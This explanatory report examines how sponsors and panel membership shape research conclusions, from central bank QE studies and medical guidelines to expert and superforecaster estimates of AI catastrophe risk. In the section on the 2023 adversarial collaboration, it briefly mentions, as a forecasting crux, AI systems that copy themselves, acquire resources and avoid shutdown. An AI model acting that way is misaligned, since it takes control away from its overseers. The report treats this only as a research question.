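Central banks, like companies, can have a stake in the findings of research they sponsor. After the 2008 financial crisis, they bought government bonds and other assets on a huge scale to raise output and inflation, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists then wrote much of the research on whether it had worked. The nearest equivalents in AI are a company's safety staff, or a government institute that assesses a policy its own ministers have adopted.

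*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Papers with at least one central bank author estimated an average peak effect on output of 1.75 per cent, compared with 1.00 per cent in papers by academics alone. The medians were 1.53 and 1.00 per cent. Every central bank paper that reported on statistical significance found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers that did so. Central bankers also used more favourable adjectives in their abstracts.

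The gap on inflation was even wider relative to the average estimate. It remained after Fabo and colleagues accounted for the type of economic model, and it was about the same among peer-reviewed papers.

#### Careers as the suspected channel

Because central banks do not pay economists for each finding, the researchers looked at promotions. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale and followed central bank authors to their next recorded career change. Reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with an improvement of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from Economist to Senior Economist.

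This result is based on 27 people, some of whom appear more than once. It disappears if the sample includes authors with no recorded career change within five years, which Fabo and colleagues attribute to out-of-date CVs and fixed review periods. They also found no significant link between promotions and estimates of inflation. This counts against the career explanation, because central bankers and academics differed at least as much on inflation as on output.

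The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed QE, so its economists should find weak effects if economists lean towards their employer's view. At the peak, the effects they found on output were 0.88 percentage points weaker than those academics found, while economists at other central banks found stronger effects than academics did. However, only two Bundesbank papers covered output. Fabo and colleagues also found no sign that economists reported more favourable results for their own bank's programme than for other banks' programmes, though few papers covered more than one programme.

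Central bank managers have the opportunity to influence research. Fabo and colleagues surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks and used 24 replies. A twenty-fifth bank replied but asked to withdraw its answers after the researchers first circulated their paper. Nine of the 24 banks said that management reviews every paper before release, and 16 said that the head of research always has to approve papers. At eight, the bank's board is at least sometimes involved in approval. Fabo and colleagues point out that much of this involvement may simply improve the research.

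They do not argue that readers should discount central bank research. People who are optimistic about policy may choose to work at central banks, which would be a selection effect rather than a result of pressure. The academics may also be wrong, since nobody knows the true effect of QE.

#### A dispute over a few large estimates

*Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) reanalysed the same data and found that much of the gap depended on a handful of central bank papers with very large estimates. Ordinary regression squares each paper's distance from the fitted line, which gives papers far from the line a lot of weight. For purchases worth 1 per cent of a country's GDP, methods that give such papers less weight reduced the gap in the peak effect on output from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 with one method and 0.02 with another. Most of the gaps were no longer statistically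 significant. Weale and Wieladek say that the findings on tone and careers still hold.

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty shades of QE: Robust evidence*, replied that there was no reason to give the large estimates less weight. Several had appeared in respectable journals, and central bankers, including Ben Bernanke, had cited some in speeches. They argued that a scientist who studies earthquakes would not play down the big ones. Their new analysis estimated the gap at each point in the range of results. It was positive throughout and largest among the highest estimates, but mostly not statistically significant.

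Each side is right about a different question. There is fairly weak evidence that a typical central bank paper is more optimistic than a typical academic one, but better evidence that the most optimistic papers come from central banks, and those papers may matter most to policy. The earthquake comparison still goes too far, because nobody doubts that the earthquakes happened, while an estimate can be inaccurate even if officials cite it.

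Both sides had an interest in the result. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the papers in the sample while they worked at the Bank of England, and Wieladek contributed to two more. Their joint paper is among those that frequently appear in Fabo and colleagues' list of the largest estimates. Fabo works for Slovakia's central bank, Jančoková works for the European Central Bank, and a third author sits on the Slovak bank's board. Their finding went against their employers' interests, which counts a little in its favour.

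### Committee members with conflicts of interest

Governments and professional bodies often ask a committee for advice instead of a single author, partly because they hope the members' interests will cancel out. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 studies of whether medical authors with conflicts of interest were more likely to recommend a drug or device. The review covered guidelines for doctors, reports of the committees that advise drug regulators, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, in which experts summarise a subject. In its results, a ratio above 1 means that documents with financial conflicts were more often favourable to the drug or device.

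| Type of document | Number compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All four intervals for single types of document include 1, so none of those results rules out that conflicts make no difference. For example, if 50 of every 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a treatment, the best estimate is that 63 of every 100 with conflicts would, but the interval runs from about 47 to 85. That range includes conflicted authors recommending treatments slightly less often than others, as well as much more often.

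These intervals also don't prove that conflicts are harmless. All four estimates are in the same direction, and when Nejstgaard and colleagues combined them, the interval no longer included 1. However, they chose to do the combined analysis after seeing the data, and it includes documents as different as editorials and regulators' committee reports. They also warned that 15 of the 21 studies could have compared documents that were not comparable, such as those about different drugs for different patients. A modest association seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

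The estimate for opinion pieces is about twice the others. An editorial has one or a few authors and no agreed procedure, so a personal leaning can affect its conclusions more. That would fit Murrie's finding that allegiance affected the psychopathy scores more than the scores based on facts such as age. The interval for opinion pieces runs from 0.91 to 7.55, so the higher estimate may also be due to chance.

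Poor disclosure makes all these figures harder to trust. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study of more than 200 American guidelines, half of which gave no information about funding or the authors' financial conflicts. If researchers count an author with undisclosed payments as free of conflicts, the two groups become more alike and the ratio tends to move towards 1. Guidelines without any conflicts are also scarce. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies and found that most guidelines had authors with industry ties. That may be one reason Nejstgaard and colleagues could compare only 86 guidelines.

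Conflict-of-interest rules do not always produce committees on which most members are free of financial ties. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts of interest. Twenty-five of them had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Anyone relying on such a rule for an AI panel should check the panel's members against it.

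#### What members do for a living

A committee member can favor one conclusion without taking money from any company. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of such members, covering 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (risk ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists read the scans, so screening brings them work, and they probably also think well of a technique they have spent years learning.

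Twelve guidelines are far too few to settle the question, and the causation could be reversed, since an organisation that already favours screening may be more likely to invite radiologists. Radiologists also know things about mammograms that other doctors don't, so a panel without one is not obviously more reliable. An AI panel would face the same problem with people who build the models and people who have made a career of warning about them, because both have knowledge the panel needs and opinions about the answer.

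#### The dispute over genetically engineered crops

People also disagree about what counts as a conflict. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, found no substantiated evidence that genetically engineered foods on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab argued in the journal PLOS ONE in 2017 that six of the twenty members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict-of-interest policy, and objected that Krimsky and Schwab had used their own definition.

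The critics had a good case for fuller disclosure, because listing the members' ties would have let readers judge them and done the Academies little harm. But the dispute is not evidence that the conclusion was biased. Nobody gave the same question to a second committee without such ties, and the fourteen members whom Krimsky and Schwab did not accuse signed the same report. Disclosure would not have settled the argument about the crops either, since the six members' ties would have given people who distrusted the finding more reason to do so.

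### Researchers' opinions before they start

Money and profession matter partly because they are associated with opinions, and opinions might also affect research on their own. Two experiments suggest that opinions affect how people judge others' research. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic study in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists. The manuscripts were identical except for whether they found the activists to be better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning psychologists gave a higher rating to the version that favored the activists. In a later Norwegian experiment, researchers rated a study's design more highly when it came with a left-liberal conclusion. Because the experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, the conclusions must have caused the difference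 in ratings.

It is harder to test whether researchers' opinions also alter their results. Borjas and Breznau used a project in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, received the same survey data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as housing and health care. The organisers first asked the participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Each team then reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, and designed its own analysis.

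The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in between. Of the estimates from teams that opposed immigration, 11.9 per cent showed a significant loss of support for social programmes, compared with 2.8 per cent of those from teams that favoured it. After allowing for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, they found a statistically significant gap between the two groups (p = 0.008).

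They traced most of the gap to how the teams set up their analyses. Five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants already present or new arrivals each year, accounted for about two-thirds of it. None is improper. Other participants rated each design without seeing its results, and on average they gave both camps' designs lower marks than the moderate teams' designs. Strong opinions may have led to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may also prefer conventional designs.

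Breznau had helped run the original project, which concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. He and Borjas now argue that the original analysis hid the effect of researchers' opinions because it held the teams' modelling choices constant. If opinions affect results through those choices, holding them constant removes that effect, just as adjusting for lung cancer would hide some of smoking's effect on lifespan.

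#### The critics and the reply

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published figures but concluded that they were an artefact of three decisions. The first, which they call a coding error, in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect of opinion was no longer statistically significant. The other two concerned how to construct the outcome and weight the estimates. When they used the original project's choices for these, the effect was again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

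The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with the critics, explains that the four teams added nothing to the estimate because Borjas and Breznau compared teams within categories of academic discipline, and each of the four was alone in its category. The post also reports that the critics tried 84 versions of the analysis and that opinion had no significant effect in 81 of them. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two very similar versions.

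Borjas and Breznau had run a similar check and got the opposite result. They found an effect in 88 per cent of the 883 versions they tried, though by a looser standard (p below 0.10). The results of such checks depend on which versions the analyst considers reasonable to include. In this dispute about whether analysts' choices determine their conclusions, the critics and the authors could therefore each report that their own conclusion was robust.

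In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error. They say the critics presented nothing that requires a correction, and that the original article had already acknowledged its small sample and other limits. The original article did describe the work as exploratory and conceded that nine teams were too few to measure the effect of anti-immigration views reliably.

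The finding is contested, and little should rest on it. The result from 71 teams depended on how the four teams were treated, which matters more than whether that treatment was an error or a defensible choice. The simple averages were also close together, and the gap became large and significant only after adjusting for discipline. However, Auspurg and Brüderl have not shown that opinions make no difference, since a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

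Neither side disputes how widely the estimates varied. Competent teams given the same data and question reached opposite answers. A sponsor that could see which designs led to which answers could pick a team whose honest work would reach the conclusion the sponsor wanted.

### Why a risk ratio cannot identify a cause

Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results. Their data establish an association, and an association of that size could arise without a single biased trial. Suppose that trials of promising drugs succeed 80 per cent of the time and trials of doubtful drugs 40 per cent, whoever pays. Suppose also that companies are good at spotting promising drugs, so that these make up 75 per cent of company trials but only 40 per cent of the others. Then

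company trials: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% favourable

other trials: 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 40% = 56% favourable

and the risk ratio is 70 / 56 = 1.25, almost exactly what Lundh and colleagues found. The invented figures do not show that this is what happens in medicine. The low agreement between results and conclusions in industry studies suggests that it is not the whole story. But no amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish the innocent explanation from the guilty one, because a larger sample only makes the interval narrower.

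It helps more to compare only economists who studied the same QE programme. When Fabo and colleagues did this, the central bankers were still more optimistic in all 36 versions of the analysis. The number of versions that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level fell from 25 to 17, partly because the comparison left fewer papers. It also helps to find a sponsor who wants the opposite answer, as the Bundesbank apparently did. If conclusions follow the sponsor's wishes in both directions, a general difference in competence between insiders and outsiders becomes a less likely explanation. Selection does not become less likely, because sceptics of QE may have preferred to work for the Bundesbank.

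A ratio, like any gap between two reports, also does not show which group is right. Passive smoking is unusual because later evidence confirmed the harm, so the reviews by authors with tobacco ties were wrong. There is still no agreed answer for QE. No comparable study of AI risk assessments exists, and the medical ratios vary too much with the sponsor and the type of document to be applied to AI.

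The ratios give a rough idea of how much a reader should worry about who sponsored a study. In the worst case, where the entire gap is bias, a ratio of 1.27 means that about one in five favourable industry results, (1.27 − 1) / 1.27, would not have been favourable under other sponsors. For the passive smoking reviews, with a ratio of 7, the share is about six in seven. A reader who dismissed every favourable company-funded drug trial would therefore throw out about four sound results for each biased one, but it would have been sensible to dismiss the favourable industry-funded tobacco reviews.

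## How estimates of AI risk vary with who is asked

No study has compared AI risk assessments by sponsor, but researchers have asked groups with different backgrounds the same questions about AI. The gaps between the groups' answers show how far a sponsor could move a conclusion by choosing whom to ask, though not that any sponsor has done so.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

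From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on particular risks and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments.

The organisers looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose from hundreds of applicants. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI. About 42 per cent of all the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement treat AI risk as a priority. The organisers acknowledged that their experts might not represent their fields.

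Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, and later in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive explanations. The AI forecasts in the table come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The forecasts for all causes together come from Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's people within five years.

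| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

The AI rows give the medians for AI experts only. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every source of extinction the tournament covered, but the difference was much larger for AI. A sponsor could therefore have got an estimate of AI extinction risk about eight times lower by hiring superforecasters instead of AI experts, without asking anyone to change an answer.

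Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The participants who finished the tournament may not have been representative of their groups. About 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. If experts who thought extinction far-fetched were more likely to lose patience and leave during the months-long tournament, the final gap would overstate the difference between experts and superforecasters. Some participants also said they were tired by the time the groups mixed.

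The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, the organisers asked some people for odds instead of percentages and showed them different examples of unlikely events. Their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed, but the organisers had not tested them this way.

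### Eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two groups had not engaged with each other properly. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people with opposing views settle in advance on tests or questions that could change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

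Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Because the researchers selected participants for these views, the initial gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is among experts. The study is informative about whether eight weeks of argument changed that gap.

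Employees of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group. They also recommended background reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no comparable programme of sceptical reading and sessions.

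This arrangement would have been a good reason to distrust the result if the sceptics had been persuaded. They were not, so the funder's role matters more for the concerned group's estimates, which depend on whom Open Philanthropy's staff knew and thought could argue the case well. The tournament's AI experts, whom the organisers recruited more widely, gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction, while the concerned group began at 25 per cent for existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but probably not broad enough to explain an eightfold difference.

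The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which the two summarised each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
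|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher forecast than the most worried sceptic. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments do not seem to have been the main reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because of how the public and policymakers were responding to AI risk. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group as a whole did not clearly become more worried.

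The unusual definition of catastrophe explains little of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32 per cent and 1 per cent. Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem either. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments much as that group would have, though a few participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

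One concerned participant thought that the two groups started from opposite defaults. The sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. The concerned group listed the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those. Suppose there are five steps, each with an even chance. Then

if extinction requires all five: 0.5⁵ = 3% chance of extinction

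if survival requires all five: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% chance of extinction

The numbers are invented, but they show how two careful people can agree that every step is uncertain and still reach opposite conclusions. Whoever appoints a panel also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, which of these calculations its members will find natural.

#### Questions that might settle the dispute

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and four into longer ones that took about an hour. Forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out the remaining number from

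P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

For example, a concerned participant might start with a forecast of 25 per cent and give some reassuring event a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the event would lower their forecast to 6.2 per cent, its absence must raise the forecast to 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

The same equation limits how much a consistent sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Small expected changes therefore follow partly from arithmetic and do not prove that sceptics are stubborn.

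One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1 per cent chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk roughly tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. METR's 2026 finding about small rogue deployments is close to this question but does not clearly answer it, and the two camps could easily disagree about whether such a finding counts.

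The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about whose judgement counts as evidence. The organisers scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecast, as a percentage of the change from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, which scored 1.15 per cent. It scored only 0.43 per cent for the concerned group. The question of whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would change their minds scored 2.43 per cent for the concerned group and zero for the median sceptic. Participants were probably treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. A sponsor who relies on a panel made up only of alignment researchers is therefore unlikely to persuade sceptics.

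People who agreed about future events could still disagree about the risk. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43 per cent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, compared with 2 per cent among the sceptics. When the organisers asked all 22 how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming, and others as evidence that people had learned to control AI.

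These conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants treated this as one of the most alarming possibilities when they spent ten minutes on it, but when they spent an hour, their median forecast was that such events would lower the risk of existential catastrophe to 17 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent.

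#### Closer views over a thousand years

The groups agreed more when the organisers widened the definition of harm and extended the period to the year 3023. The wider definition covered any case in which AI caused extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
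|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures total more than 30 per cent because medians of separate answers don't have to add up. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 per cent for the concerned group and 90 per cent for the sceptics.

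Karger concluded that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. That is right if the gap between the two groups is measured in percentage points. The gap was about 20 points for existential catastrophe by 2100, grew to 27 under the wider definition of harm, and fell to 10 only when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years. But if the gap is measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing came from the wider definition of harm. The concerned group's median was 167 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, 4.6 times for the wider set of harms by 2100, and 1.3 times over a thousand years.

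The medians also make the groups look more alike than they were. More than three-quarters of the concerned participants gave a higher chance of at least one of these harms than the median sceptic did. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also largely guesswork, as many participants said of their long-range forecasts. Still, the two groups will look irreconcilable to a sponsor who asks only about extinction this century, but a sponsor who asks about severe harm over a longer period will find considerable common ground.

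### How a panel's make-up and its averaging rule change the answer

The final medians from the 2023 project give a rough idea of how much a panel's membership could matter. Suppose a sponsor appoints ten people, and each concerned member answers 20 per cent and each sceptic 0.12 per cent. With eight concerned members and two sceptics, the mean is

(8 × 20% + 2 × 0.12%) / 10 = 16.0%

The median is 20 per cent, because the fifth and sixth of the ten answers are both 20 per cent.

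Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and turn the result back into a probability:

odds for a concerned member = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds for a sceptic = 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.00120

combined odds = 0.25^0.8 × 0.00120^0.2 = 0.0860

probability = 0.0860 / 1.0860 = 7.9%

If the panel instead has two concerned members and eight sceptics, the mean is (2 × 20% + 8 × 0.12%) / 10 = 4.1%. The median is 0.12%. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.25^0.2 × 0.00120^0.8 = 0.00349, or a probability of 0.35%.

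| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concerned, 2 sceptical | 16.0% | 20% | 7.9% |
| 5 concerned, 5 sceptical | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 concerned, 8 sceptical | 4.1% | 0.12% | 0.35% |

Replacing six of the ten members changes the mean by a factor of 4, the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 23 and the median by a factor of 167. The result therefore depends on the rule for combining answers as well as on the membership. The evenly split panel can report either 10 per cent or 1.7 per cent, depending on the rule it uses.

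Each rule has a weakness that a sponsor could exploit. The highest answers dominate the mean, so a few alarmed members can keep it high. Very low answers sharply reduce the geometric mean of odds. If the two sceptics on the first panel had both said 0.0001 per cent, the lowest final forecast in the 2023 project, the mean would still be 16.0 per cent, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 7.9 to 2.0 per cent. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but on a panel with two distant camps it depends mostly on which camp has the majority. The median is 20 per cent with six concerned members and 0.12 per cent with four, so two appointments can decide the result.

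Results from real panels would be less clear-cut, because members of each camp differ among themselves and might compromise on a joint text. The 2023 participants did not have to agree on a number. But weeks of discussion barely changed their forecasts, so a sponsor can't count on debate to offset an unbalanced membership.

### Whether track records can pick the panel

Past accuracy gives a sponsor little basis for choosing which group of forecasters to appoint. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored participants on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

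Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

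The AI results surprised the experts less, which is some reason to trust them more on AI risk. But the four measures all rose with the same wave of progress, so they amount to little more than one test. They also tested views about how fast AI would improve, while the groups in the 2023 project disagreed sharply about the danger even though both expected very capable AI this century.

The institute checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A sponsor would therefore have had a good reason to choose the best short-term forecasters, but little evidence that their estimates for 2100 were better than anyone else's.

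Expertise and practice helped, as both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to use panels. It is a weaker reason to use the median for extinction risk, where the errors of two camps with widely different estimates may not cancel out.

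Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, median forecasts were close on four of five AI benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills. That is encouraging for assessments of next year's models, but we can't infer much from it about forecasts for the end of the century.

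### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has a broader membership than the tournament did. It began in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The panel answers a new set of questions, called a wave, every month or so.

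An early mistake shows that even a well-staffed panel can produce a misleading number. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 best matched reality. Their forecast was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the probability of the scenario. But expecting a candidate to win 23 per cent of the vote is different from giving that candidate a 23 per cent chance of victory. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

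In the survey wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than experts, the reverse of 2022. They have not necessarily become more worried about extinction, since fifty deaths is a low threshold. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters tend to rely on precedent, and past accidents and attacks are a useful guide to such events. Any claim that one profession is more worried should therefore specify the outcome it is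 worried about.

The experts gave much lower estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
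|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe of the same size by the same date at 12 per cent, without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel's estimate is lower, at 10 per cent, even assuming rapid progress, and even though AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. The newer panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on people involved in effective altruism. But the wording also differed, and some experts may have become less worried over four years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to recruitment.

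Figures from another expert panel in 2026 look far more alarming. Its members judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, as reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These estimates assume that current trajectories continue, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

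Much of the contrast comes from the definition of a catastrophe. The MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The financial threshold is about the same as the one in the institute's question about a major harm event. The institute's experts gave that event a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one in four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). MIT's experts still seem more pessimistic, since the chance of at least one of their 24 catastrophes can't be lower than 21.5 per cent, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 10 per cent and 0.08 per cent.

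These figures do not show whether people who work for AI companies give lower estimates of catastrophe than other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median expert's catastrophe forecasts but did not break them down by employer or publish matching figures for superforecasters. In the panel's first three waves, economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people from industry made similar forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. That counts against the common belief that people in the AI industry expect much faster progress than others do, but it is not evidence about their views on danger. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few for a breakdown by employer to reliably reveal anything but a large difference.

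## Company and donor money in AI research and policy advice

Researchers have measured company funding of AI research far more often than they have tested its effects. The measurements show how much of the field depends on companies, but none includes what the papers concluded about risk.

### Counting funders and employers

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so "Big Tech" in the title also covers smaller firms. The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The table gives their figures for 2018 to 2022.

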